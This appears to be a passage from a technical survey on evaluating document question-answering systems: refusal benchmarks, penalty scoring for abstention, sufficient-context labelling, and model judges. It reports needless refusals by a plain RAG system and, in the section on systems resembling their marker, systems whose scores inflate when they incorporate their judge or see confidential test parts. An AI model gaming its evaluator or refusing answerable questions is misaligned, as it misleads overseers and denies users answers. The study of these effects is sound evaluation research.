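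Four models wrote the altered questions and passages, choosing from 176 written instructions, and all four had to approve each one. Requiring a unanimous vote was sensible because, in the set with one document per question, models approved 91.0 percent of their own work but only 82.1 percent of one another's. The average agreement between two judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.19, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A human expert checked a sample of the unanimously approved questions from each set and accepted 93.1 percent in the single-document set and 88.3 percent in the multi-document set.

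Missing information was the hardest defect to create in the multi-document set. Judges approved 72.5 percent of the drafts for this defect, compared with 97.1 percent for false premises. A writer can add a false premise by changing one phrase, but removing a fact requires finding every passage that gives it. Test makers who delete documents also have to find every document that gives the fact.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy with one document, at 73.0 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best with several, at 47.4 percent. These figures count only refusals that give the right reason, which greatly lowers some models' scores. With one document, GPT-4o refused 95.7 percent of the questions it should have refused, but gave the right reason in only 54.1 percent of those refusals, so its refusal accuracy was about 52 percent. It also refused 62.8 percent of the questions it should have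 answered.

The models' refusal accuracy with one document was 76 to 98 percent when information was missing, but no model got above 31.1 percent when the information was at the wrong level of detail. Part of that gap may come from the benchmark's labels. If the manager asks for the average repair cost at the plants that failed and the system replies that the Gdansk cost is missing, she would find that reply useful, but *RefusalBench* would count it as a refusal for the wrong reason. The models often gave "missing information" as their reason for refusing when the intended defect was something else.

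### HopRefusalBench and defects inside a chain

*RefusalBench* gives the model a fixed set of passages, whereas *HopRefusalBench* lets it search and hides the defect in a chain of two to five steps. To build the test, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) took unanswerable questions from existing datasets and used links between Wikipedia pages to add sensible steps before or after them. Each of the resulting 889 questions is unanswerable for one of three reasons: the answer is unknown, a premise is false, or the question lacks necessary context. The defect can come at the beginning, middle or end of the chain.

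| Position | Question about the inspection library | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | What did the last repair cost at the plant that will fail next year? | The Leeds or Porto cost |
| Middle | What did the repair cost at the plant that the Gdansk inspector visited next? | The Leeds or Porto cost |
| End | What did the repair cost at the plant whose failure somebody reported by email? | An invented Gdansk cost |

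Ten models could each make up to eight searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A reply counted as correct if it identified the intended defect and either refused, asked for clarification or qualified the answer. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, answered 42.9 percent of the questions correctly. A manual check found 80 of 89 questions sound, so faulty questions explain only a small part of the low scores.

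All ten models did best when the defect came at the end of the chain. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 55.4 percent there, compared with 31.2 percent for the middle and 29.6 percent for the beginning. The mix of causes doesn't explain the gap between middle and end, since false premises make up 59 percent of the questions in both groups. A system that finds nothing at the last step has no further steps to search, but after an earlier defect it can keep searching, and the later results can make the question look sound.

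Xie and colleagues also asked the same questions without search. Depending on the model, adding search overturned 20.4 to 67.3 percent of correct refusals and corrected only 4.2 to 16.9 percent of the other replies. One question assumed that the retired athlete Bo Jackson still played for a team. Without search, Kimi K2.5 identified the mistake, but after seven searches it treated his role as an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox as proof that he was on the team.

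Search can reduce a model's correct refusals without making it invent more answers. With search, Qwen3.6-27B lost 67.3 percent of its correct refusals, the most of any model. But the share of its replies that were invented answers also fell, from 47.2 to 26.1 percent, because on 54.8 percent of the questions it used up its searches and never replied. Asking it for a final answer when its searches ran out might have recovered some of the refusals.

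GPT-5.4 almost always gave a reply and still lost 36.4 percent of its correct refusals. It also gained new ones, so its score fell only from 28.5 to 25.2 percent. Each model answered each question once with search and once without, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

Thakur and colleagues give better evidence that repeated searching can do harm. They tested 40 set-ups, made up of 27 models, 13 of which ran both with and without extended reasoning. Compared with no search, a single search made models abstain significantly more often in 38 set-ups. Allowing up to two more rounds of searching then reduced abstention significantly in 30 set-ups, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5 to 69.3 percent. Unfinished replies can't explain the drop in abstention, because the researchers excluded them from the abstention rate.

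### Why some tests look easy and others hard

In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, by contrast, all three systems correctly handled all 20 questions whose answers weren't in the library. To write these questions, an agent explored the invented company's files and asked about a closely related detail that they didn't contain. Twenty questions leave a good deal of uncertainty, since a system that fails one time in seven would still get all 20 right about 5 percent of the time. But this result is too far from 42.9 percent for chance to explain the difference.

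| Test | What the system faces | What counts as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIAD | Five irrelevant passages | Noticing that they are insufficient | 94 to over 99% |
| *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* | A plain gap in a large library | Recognizing the gap | 20 of 20 for each system |
| UAEval4RAG, recent news | A plain gap in a large library | An acceptable response | 77 to 97% |
| *RefusalBench*, one document | Six kinds of defect | Refusing for the right reason | Best 73.0% |
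| *RefusalBench*, several documents | Six kinds of defect | Refusing for the right reason | Best 47.4% |
| *HopRefusalBench* | A defect inside a chain | Refusing for the right reason | Best 42.9% |

The tests used different models, so the table doesn't show how much each difference in design matters. Comparisons within a single test are more informative, and they suggest that models do much worse when the defect is hidden. Models in *RefusalBench* handled plain missing information well, and those in *HopRefusalBench* did better when the gap came at the end of the chain. The 20 questions in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* concern plain gaps, so a model could score high on them and still score low on hidden defects.

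Checking the reason a model gives for refusing affects scores in *RefusalBench*, as GPT-4o's results show, but has very little effect in *HopRefusalBench*. When models refused in *HopRefusalBench*, they gave the right reason 84.7 to 98.4 percent of the time. Accepting any refusal would have raised the best score only from 42.9 to about 45 percent, because the models' main problem was failing to refuse.

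The instructions probably contributed to that. Muhamed and colleagues listed the possible reasons for refusing in the prompt, whereas Xie and colleagues did not tell the models that they could decline. Peng and colleagues found that, on a library built from MuSiQue's passages, a different prompt raised acceptable responses to unanswerable questions from 61.7 to 85.8 percent but lowered correct answers to answerable ones from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. A company that tells its system to admit gaps should therefore expect better results than those in *HopRefusalBench*, and it should test the system with the same instructions that its employees will use.

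### Are false premises and vague questions a different skill?

One objection to *RefusalBench* and *HopRefusalBench* is that they test several abilities at once. To report that the Gdansk cost is missing, a system has to detect that no document supports an answer. To correct the premise that Turin failed, it has to find D3, which records that Turin passed. To ask which plant the user means, it has to detect that several plants fit the description.

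The results support this objection. On *HopRefusalBench*, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B handled 59.0 percent of the false premises, 27.4 percent of the questions with unknown answers and 8.1 percent of those that lacked context. False premises make up 55 percent of the questions, which raises its overall score to 42.9 percent. The score would be 31.5 percent if the three causes counted equally. The models that Peng and colleagues tested also did much worse on vague questions, where 17 to 70 percent of responses were acceptable, than on questions drawn from recent news.

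Such differences justify reporting separate scores, but not leaving these questions out. The kind of defect a question has often depends on the library. "What did the repair cost at the plant that failed?" is vague in the inspection library because three plants failed, but it would be clear if only Leeds had failed. "Why did Turin fail?" has a false premise because of D3. Without D3, the library would contain nothing about whether Turin passed. In each case, the system has to compare the question with the documents before it can respond properly.

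Test makers disagree about that last case, in which the library neither supports nor contradicts a premise. When asked about copper horse armor, Qwen3 32B said that no such item existed. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure, because the model couldn't know what players had added to the game since its training. The instructions in *RefusalBench*, however, tell models to report a false premise when the documents contradict it or fail to support it. A model that followed them would give the kind of reply that *DeclineCraft* penalizes. Thakur and colleagues have the better rule for a company library, since a plant may have failed an inspection whose report nobody has filed yet.

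The choice of rule also affects whether newer models appear to be improving. The models in *RefusalBench* date from 2025 or earlier, while *DeclineCraft* includes several from 2026. Under *DeclineCraft*'s strict rule, Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between abstention and either a model's size or its release date. When models were given no documents, extended reasoning significantly reduced abstention in 8 of 13, by 14 points on average, mostly because they began to deny the premise instead. The findings on reasoning and release dates change if a denial counts as abstention.

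A test maker can check this behavior by asking "Why did Turin fail its inspection?" with D3 in the library and again after removing it. The system should first reply that Turin passed, then that the documents don't show whether Turin failed.

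## How should declining to answer be scored?

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, a system that is only 5 percent sure of an answer should still guess, because guessing scores 0.05 points on average and refusing scores none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that declining is never the best reply under such marking, whatever the system believes about the answer. Adding a search step doesn't change this, since guessing still scores higher on average than refusing whenever the search finds nothing convincing. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

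Unanswerable questions weaken the incentive to guess but don't remove it. SQuAD 2.0 gives a point for declining when the paragraph holds no answer. If a system estimates a 10 percent chance that the answer is missing, declining earns 0.1 points on average. The system still scores higher on average by guessing if its best answer has a 15 percent chance of being right.

### A penalty for wrong answers

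The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let a right answer score 1, a wrong one −k and a refusal 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − k(1 − p) on average. That is at least as good as declining when:

p ≥ k / (k + 1)

The system should answer if it is at least 50 percent sure when k = 1, 80 percent sure when k = 4, and 90 percent sure when k = 9. Ordinary accuracy is the case k = 0, where any guess is worth making.

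Here are two invented systems on the same 100 questions:

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 85 | 15 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Cautious | 77 | 3 | 20 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The eager system is more accurate, but it scores clearly lower than the cautious one when each wrong answer deducts four points. The cautious system gives eight fewer right answers and twelve fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher whenever k, the penalty per wrong answer, is above 8/12, or about 0.67.

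Some tests use the same rule on a different scale. Another version gives 1 for a right answer, 0.8 for a refusal and 0 for an error, so the eager system scores 0.85 and the cautious one 0.93. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, which for the same threshold gives 0.2 for a right answer, −0.8 for an error and 0 for a refusal. All three versions rank systems identically, but the same performance can score 0.93 on one scale and 0.65 on another.

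On the scale with k, a system that declines every question scores 0, so a system with a negative score would have done better by declining them all. A refusal also scores 0 whether or not the library holds the answer, so the maximum score on a test with 20 unanswerable questions in 100 is 0.80.

### Who should choose the penalty?

The best person to set k is someone who knows how much harm an error does. Suppose a right answer saves the manager 10 minutes of searching, and a wrong one makes her spend 40 minutes correcting a budget. Then k is 40/10, or 4. If a wrong answer could leave a faulty valve in service, k might be 100, and the system should answer only when it is at least 99 percent sure.

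The makers of a public benchmark don't know who will use the systems or for what, so they can't tell how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. They suggest printing the marking rule with each question. The exact penalty then matters less, because a good system can adapt to the stated penalty, as students do in exams that deduct marks for wrong answers.

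They tried this with four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. As a simple safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. When the question stated no rule, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

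Smaller models may not respond to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75 percent, they declined 20 percent of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the share by less than one percentage point. The models evidently responded to the wording of the prompt rather than the penalty. Training doesn't easily fix this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train one model on many thresholds, after which its rate of false answers still varied little with the threshold.

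A high refusal rate under a stated penalty doesn't show that a system is weighing its chances. A test maker can check this by asking the same questions at two confidence thresholds. A system that follows the rule may decline a question at 90 percent that it answered at 50 percent, but it should never do the reverse.

For a company choosing a product, it makes more sense to leave the scoring rule out of the prompt and apply it when grading the answers. Employees won't type a penalty after each question, so the company wants to know how the product behaves without one.

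### Reporting three rates

Systems that behave very differently can also get the same score. With k = 4, a system with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones scores 0.60, and so does a system with 60 right answers and 40 refusals. A manager who checks every figure anyway might want the first system, while one who copies figures straight into a budget needs the second.

The alternative is to publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and let readers apply their own penalty. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* sorts replies into "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, reports that the older model o4-mini got 24 percent of questions right, got 75 percent wrong and declined 1 percent. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the shares were 22 percent right, 26 percent wrong and 52 percent declined. o4-mini is slightly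 more accurate, but with a penalty of k = 1 for each wrong answer, it scores −0.51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −0.04.

A test of document question answering should report these rates separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, because the proportion of each can change which system scores highest. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, compared several systems on 100 questions about Korean policy reports, ten of them unanswerable. On the 90 answerable questions, two simplified versions of the MARO system scored about 0.1 higher than a plain RAG system on a scale from 0 to 2. Over all 100 questions, they scored slightly lower than the plain system, because it declined all ten unanswerable ones. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the order changed entirely because of the unanswerable questions, and the test makers chose how many of those to include.

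A buyer choosing a system still has to combine the rates into a score. Calculating the score for several values of the penalty k shows whether the choice depends on k, and if it doesn't, there is no need to agree on a value.

### Marking against the library or against the search results

These rates depend on what counts as a justified refusal. Suppose an employee asks what the Leeds repair cost, but the search misses invoice D5 and the system declines to answer. The refusal was needless for the employee, since the library holds the answer, but the model was right to decline because nothing it read gave the cost.

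| What happened | Refusal marked against the library | Refusal marked against the search results |
|---|---|---|
| The search found D5 | Wrong | Wrong |
| The search missed D5 | Wrong | Right |
| The question was about Gdansk, whose cost no document gives | Right | Right |

A buyer should look at the scores based on what the library contains, because they show how often employees will fail to get an answer that exists. An engineer can use the scores based on what the search returned to decide whether to repair the search or the model. Used alone, these scores would be misleading, because a system with a broken search could decline every question and get a perfect score.

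To score against the search results, somebody has to decide whether each set of retrieved documents contains enough information to answer the question (sufficient context). Each system retrieves different documents, so 500 questions and five systems produce 2,500 sets to judge. A set without a gold document is not necessarily insufficient, so checking for gold documents can't replace these judgments.

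### Why the shortcut fails as search improves

In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) tested this shortcut on 858 questions from RECOR, a collection of conversations with short follow-up questions. Four search methods of increasing quality each supplied five documents per question. The judge model phi-4 read the conversation, the reference answer and the five documents, and decided whether the documents supported the core of the answer fully, partly or not at all.

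| Search method | Sets without a gold document | Share of those that held the answer | Precision of "no gold, so refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords from the latest question | 72% | 28% | 0.68 |
| Keywords from the whole conversation | 35% | 45% | 0.44 |
| Keywords from a model's expanded queries | 23% | 68% | 0.18 |
| Expanded queries plus search by meaning | 18% | 72% | 0.10 |

The shortcut treats any set without a gold document as lacking the answer. Its precision is the share of these sets that really lacked the answer, excluding those that supported part of it. With the best search, the shortcut was right for about one set in ten. For the rest, it would reward a system for declining and penalize it for answering correctly.

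One question was why glucose meters don't react to other sugars. The search found a document explaining that the meter's enzyme is specific to one form of glucose. The gold document contains the same passage, but the gold record listed the retrieved document as irrelevant. The same error could occur with the inspection library. If the search finds D7, the copy of the Gdansk email, but not the original D4, a marker using the shortcut would conclude that the system should not name Gdansk.

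Precision fell partly because a good search seldom leaves the model without an answer, so even a few overlooked documents outnumber the real failures. The label also became less informative. The share of insufficient sets it caught, minus the share of sufficient sets it wrongly flagged, fell from 0.52 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

A lenient judge could produce the same pattern by accepting any document on the right topic, so Kochergin and Konovalov made several checks. The simplest, which used no judge, was to count how many of the sets without gold contained a nearly word-for-word copy of a gold document under another name. The share was 1.6 percent for the weakest search and 16.4 percent for the third method, but only 9.5 percent for the best. Copies alone can't account for the whole effect, but they show that the gold record was missing answers.

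Precision also fell with other judges, from 0.84 to 0.21 with Qwen3-14B and from 0.70 to 0.21 in a blind audit of 250 sets by Claude Opus 5.5. When the documents came from unrelated conversations, phi-4 accepted 4.1 percent of the sets and Qwen3-14B accepted none. On MTRAG, another collection, phi-4 accepted 59 percent of the passages that people had marked as relevant and 8 percent of those they had rejected.

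In the most convincing check, a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered questions from the disputed sets. It answered 62 to 67 percent correctly where phi-4 had found an answer despite the missing gold document, and 23 to 30 percent where phi-4 had found none. With no documents, it answered 1 percent correctly, mainly because it declined nearly every question, so that figure doesn't measure everything the model remembers. But the gap between the two kinds of sets is hard to explain unless phi-4 was mostly right.

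These errors change what a researcher would conclude. Kochergin and Konovalov listed 258 comparisons that a study of refusals might report, such as whether one model declines more than another. Replacing the shortcut with phi-4's labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of them. Replacing phi-4 with Qwen3-14B changed the significance of only 25 and the direction of none. Under the shortcut, the best predictor of insufficient context was the search engine's score, which doesn't measure whether the documents answer the question. With labels based on content, the best predictor was the answering model's own judgment, although its lead was not significant for the two strongest searches.

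Their remedy is to judge the content of every retrieved set, using models from at least two families. The test maker should first try each judge on documents from unrelated questions, as they did, and compare its judgments with human ones where any exist. The exact numbers remain uncertain because all the judges saw the reference answer and no person checked the RECOR labels. The decline itself is well established, and it also appeared on MTRAG, where people had chosen the gold passages, although precision there fell only from 0.72 to 0.50. An incomplete record does little harm with a weak search engine, so a test maker who tries the shortcut on an old search engine could easily miss the problem.

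### Is a right answer from memory a fault?

A system may answer correctly from memory even when the documents are insufficient. Do Rosario and colleagues counted every such answer as an error in their August 2026 comparison of three commercial products. The researchers were employees of one vendor, CustomGPT.ai, and gave the products unequal instructions. Only 18 of their questions had no answer in the corpus, and the products answered these in 16.7 to 98.1 percent of trials.

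The corpus may have supported some of the replies that the researchers attributed to the model's memory. They mainly describe checking the page collected for each question, so one of the other 999 pages might contain an answer.

They scored all the questions with several penalties:

| Penalty k | OpenAI | Google | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.875 | 0.815 |
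| 4 | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 |
| 9 | 0.757 | 0.588 | 0.645 |

OpenAI's product leads throughout, while Google's drops from second place to third at k = 9. That drop depends on counting true answers from memory as errors. Google's product gave 33 such answers and CustomGPT.ai's gave 6. If these counted as correct, Google's product would stay second at k = 9, with a score of about 0.70 to CustomGPT.ai's 0.67.

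The argument for penalizing such answers is that a company buys the product to answer from its own files. A system that answers anyway when the files lack a public fact will probably do the same when they lack a private invoice, although Do Rosario and colleagues have not tested this. The argument against is that an employee who asks for a public fact and gets the right one has no reason to complain.

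In this experiment, Google's product should have declined more often under either view. It gave 53 answers, of which 33, or 62 percent, were right. With k = 4, an answer is worth giving only if it is at least 80 percent likely to be right. Even with full credit for the true answers, the 53 would have earned 33 − 4 × 20 = −47 points, compared with 0 for declining.

A test maker can avoid choosing between the two views by recording separately whether an answer is true and whether the documents support it. The scoring should also distinguish a system that writes "Your documents don't give this, but from general knowledge it is X" from one that presents X as if the library contained it. The first reply lets the employee decide whether to trust X, while the second misleads her about its source even if X is true.

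### Needless refusals and hedges

The opposite fault is to decline when the library has the answer. CustomGPT.ai's product did this 289 times in about 2,900 trials. In 258 of those cases its search had returned no citations, so the search was probably at fault and the model had good reason to decline. The other 31 refusals came with citations, so an engineer should check those for excessive caution in the model.

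Khoeurn and colleagues found both faults on the same questions by sorting replies into refusals, hedges and answers. A hedge admits that the evidence is missing but then offers something else. These are the counts from the first of three runs:

| System | 10 unanswerable questions: refused / hedged / answered | 90 answerable questions: refused / hedged / answered |
|---|---|---|
| MARO | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 89 |
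| MARO with a check that can force a refusal | 7 / 3 / 0 | 11 / 1 / 78 |
| Plain RAG | 10 / 0 / 0 | 18 / 0 / 72 |

Plain RAG declined every unanswerable question, but it also declined a fifth of the answerable ones. A test that reports only unanswerable questions would therefore make it look perfect. If 10 percent of employees' questions have no answer, then for every 1,000 questions it would give 100 justified refusals and 180 needless ones. Employees who learn that most refusals are needless will stop believing the justified ones too.

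The search had found at least one gold passage in 8 of the 18 needless refusals, but it had found every gold passage in only one. Khoeurn and colleagues blame the strict instruction to decline for the refusals where some evidence was present. A system that could give a partial answer might have avoided many of these refusals.

MARO handled nine of the ten unanswerable questions correctly if hedges count as refusals, and none if they count as answers. One question was about the 2024 budget of an on-demand bus service in the city of Cheongju. MARO replied that the documents didn't give the figure, then described subsidies for ordinary buses in 2019 and 2020. A hurried reader could easily mistake those for the 2024 budget.

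Some hedges are harmless. Suppose a system tells the manager, "The documents don't give the Gdansk cost. The other two repairs cost 52,500 euros on average." Both statements are true of the library, and the average may help her plan. If the system adds that Gdansk "probably cost about the same", it is guessing. Hedges should therefore have their own category, and the marker should record whether the reply offers a substitute for the missing fact. Khoeurn and colleagues sorted replies automatically by phrases and length, a method that can't detect such substitutes.

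### Scoring a partial answer

Counting the manager's whole question as answered or declined doesn't work, because the right reply does some of each. The penalty rule works better on separate statements. In this table, each of the five facts scores 1, an invented fact scores −4, and admitting that the Gdansk cost is missing scores 1:

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Gives the five facts and admits the gap | 6 |
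| Gives the five facts and doesn't mention the gap | 5 |
| Gives the five facts and invents a Gdansk cost | 1 |
| Declines to answer at all | 0 |

Without the point for admitting that support is missing, the first two replies would get the same score, even though the second leaves the manager to notice the gap herself.

The answer with five right facts and one invented cost still scores better than a complete refusal as long as k is below 5. Longer answers make the problem worse. With k at 4, twenty right facts and one invention would score 16, more than fifteen right facts alone. A company that can't tolerate invented figures should set a limit on them, such as no more than one reply in a hundred, and compare completeness only among systems that meet it.

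### How little a small test proves

To enforce such a limit, the company needs far more unanswerable questions than most tests contain. If a system's true failure rate is f, it handles n independent questions without a mistake with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a perfect result still allows at 95 percent confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Questions, all handled correctly | Failure rate still possible |
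|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The perfect results in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* are based on 20 questions. To show a failure rate below 5 percent, the company needs 59 questions if the system makes no mistakes and 93 if it makes one.

Asking the same questions again adds little information. Do Rosario and colleagues asked each of their 18 questions three times and calculated confidence intervals from 54 trials, but the number of questions a product wrongly answered changed by at most one between rounds, so their intervals are probably too narrow. CustomGPT.ai's product wrongly answered 3 of the 18 questions, and OpenAI's wrongly answered 4. A test would need roughly 800 questions for each product to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between those rates of 16.7 and 22.2 percent.

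Each kind of defect also needs its own 59 questions, since questions about missing costs don't test how the system handles false premises. Covering all four of CoverSynth's failure families at the 5 percent level would take at least 236 questions. At the 1 percent level, labeling errors can be as common as the failures the company is trying to measure.

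## Can a language model do the marking?

A company that puts 500 questions to five systems and gets 18 statements per answer has 45,000 statements to check. At a minute each, people would need 750 hours to check them, and they would have to start again whenever a system changed. A judge model can mark all the statements after each change.

Even TREC doesn't have enough assessor time to mark everything by hand. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) reports that assessors finished the nugget marking for 56 of the 301 requests in the 2024 RAG exercise, while a judge model marked all 301. Writing a list of nuggets from scratch took an assessor about 2.5 hours. People also made 10,907 judgments of support, covering 36 requests.

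However, a model judge may be too lenient or favor text from its own family of models, and developers may tune their systems to score well with it. TREC had people and models mark the same answers, which gives good evidence on leniency and some on tuning.

### Agreement on single statements

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with TREC's assessors on 6,742 sentences and the passages they cited:

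| Label | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2,752 | 3,110 |
| Partial support | 1,652 | 2,421 |
| No support | 2,338 | 1,211 |

GPT-4o and the assessor chose the same label 56 percent of the time. Two markers who handed out labels at random in these proportions would agree 34 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

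Agreement corrected for chance is (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33. GPT-4o gave the label "no support" to only about 40 percent of the sentences that people had labeled that way. With half marks for partial support, GPT-4o's scores averaged 0.64 and people's averaged 0.53.

GPT-4o was clearly more lenient than the assessors, who may have been too strict. Another person marked 537 of the disputed sentences again. Among those from the 6,742, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51 percent and with the assessor on 31 percent. Some assessors had overlooked support in the middle of a passage, and others had apparently relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or gave half marks to a passage that was only on the same topic. One extra reader can't settle who was right overall, but if an audit treats one person's labels as the truth, some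 of that person's mistakes will be counted as the model's.

Llama 3.1 405B also marked the disputed sentences. On the same group, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors, which is worse than chance. Two models from different companies therefore made many of the same choices, whether or not those choices were correct.

### Strict one year, lenient the next

GPT-4o marked nuggets more strictly than people did. Using the same lists of facts, people marked 35.6 percent of the nuggets as fully present in the answers, and GPT-4o marked 27.2 percent. Much of the difference came from the middle label, for partly present nuggets, which GPT-4o used for 18.7 percent of nuggets and people for 6.6 percent. TREC's main score gives no half marks for this label. If it did, the averages would be close, at 36.6 percent for GPT-4o and 38.9 percent for people.

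In 2025 the difference reversed. GPT-4.1 and the assessors marked 20 systems with the same nuggets, and the scores published by Upadhyay and colleagues show that GPT-4.1 marked all 20 higher, by about 9 points on average. On support, GPT-OSS 120B scored nearly every system higher than people did, by an average of about 13 points. The models, instructions and requests had all changed since 2024, so a test maker can't assume that model marking will be as lenient or strict as it was the year before.

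### Ranking systems is easier

A judge that often mislabels single sentences can still rank systems well. If it passes 95 percent of supported statements and 40 percent of unsupported ones, a system with 80 percent of its statements supported scores 84 percent, and one with 70 percent supported scores 78.5 percent. Both scores are too high and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.5, but the better system still ranks first. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out over thousands of statements.

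TREC measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. The 45 systems of 2024 form 990 pairs. When a model wrote the nuggets and marked the answers, its ranking had a tau of 0.887 with the ranking from people who had edited a model's list of nuggets and marked by hand, so the two rankings ordered about 56 pairs differently. When people had written the nuggets from scratch, tau was 0.727, and about 135 pairs differed. This second comparison covered only 20 requests, which probably explains part of the drop. For support, tau was above 0.79.

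For a single request, the average tau was only 0.36 to 0.54, depending on the score and the human method. *The Great Nugget Recall* concludes that fully automatic marking is inadequate for debugging individual answers. Agreement improved when people edited the nuggets and the model only looked for them in the answers. In one comparison, the average tau for a single request rose from 0.49 to 0.66. A company can divide the work the same way, because people need to edit the nuggets for each question only once, and the model can then check every new system's answers against them.

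The same contrast appeared in 2025, when models graded documents for relevance from 0 to 4. The best model matched the human assessors' grade 34 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. Yet a group of models ranked the search systems much as people did.

Even a good overall ranking can be badly wrong about one system, as these support scores from 2025 show:

| System | People | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
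| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| nugget-generation | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| cru-ansR | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.41 | 0.68 |

The fourth system ranked 21st when people marked the answers and 6th when the judge did. A high tau is also easier to get when the systems differ widely, and human scores here ranged from below 0.05 to 0.84. A high tau across the whole field is therefore weak evidence that the judge can choose between two or three good systems, which is what a company usually has to do.

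### When systems resemble their marker

The TREC comparisons can't show how a judge will score future systems whose developers have learned from it. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by building a RAG system on ideas from automatic marking. In one 2025 track, selecting citations with the same kind of check that the automatic marker uses raised measured support from 0.83 to 0.99. In another track, where people did the marking, versions of the system scored between 0.59 and 0.80.

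The two tracks used different questions, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how inflated the 0.99 was. But the automatic marker gave all the versions with this selection 0.97 to 0.99, whereas people found large differences between versions. A developer relying on the automatic marks would have thought the citation problem was solved and couldn't have told which version was best.

In a separate experiment on 19 requests from 2024, Dietz and colleagues gave their system confidential parts of the test, and it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. When they compared a report with a near-perfect score to an ordinary one, they disagreed about which contained more relevant facts.

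A system can end up containing parts of its judge without anyone cheating. A developer may use the same model as the judge, or write similar instructions, because they work. The resulting system may be better, and one of the researchers found the selected citations more trustworthy, but the judge's scores no longer reliably measure how much better it is. Dietz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on relevance marking in which tau between a judge and people was 0.89 for ordinary systems. When the systems contained parts of the judge, tau fell to 0.63, and to 0.38 among the top ten.

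### Safeguards

The judge should come from a model family that none of the tested systems use. *RefusalBench* found that models approved their own test questions more often than one another's, and in other experiments models ranked themselves first when they marked their own tests. Neither finding is about judging whether a document supports a claim, so the size of the effect on that task is unknown, but choosing another family takes little effort.

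A judge from another model family also helps when a system resembles the usual judge. Three of the 2025 systems seem to be versions of the system that Dietz and colleagues built around a Llama judge. People gave them support scores of 0.59, 0.70 and 0.81. GPT-OSS, which is not from the Llama family, scored them too high, at 0.75, 0.78 and 0.90, but ranked them in the same order.

Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three judges each miss 20 percent of unsupported statements, a majority vote misses about 10 percent when their mistakes are independent, but still misses 20 percent when they all miss the same statements. The agreement between Llama and GPT-4o suggests that different model families share many of their mistakes, so test makers still need people to check statements on which all the judges agree.

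Test makers should also hide the nuggets and the marking instructions from developers. Dietz and colleagues recommend platforms that run the evaluation without revealing them. A company can do much the same by giving vendors a few practice questions and keeping the other questions and the judge's instructions private.

Control items, whose right marks the test maker already knows, can expose a faulty judge before anybody reads its results. For the inspection library, they might include:

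| Statement | Cited documents | Right mark |
|---|---|---|
| The Leeds repair cost 40,000 euros | D5 | Supported |
| The Leeds repair cost 40,000 euros | D6 | Unsupported |
| The Leeds and Porto repairs cost 105,000 euros in total | D5 and D6 | Supported |
| The Leeds and Porto repairs cost 115,000 euros in total | D5 and D6 | Unsupported |
| The Gdansk repair cost 30,000 euros | D4 | Unsupported |

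A judge that rejects the correct total probably reads the invoices one at a time, and one that accepts the wrong total isn't doing the addition. The test maker should mix these items in with ordinary statements. Passing them doesn't establish the judge's error rate on real answers. People have to mark a sample of statements from those answers to measure it.

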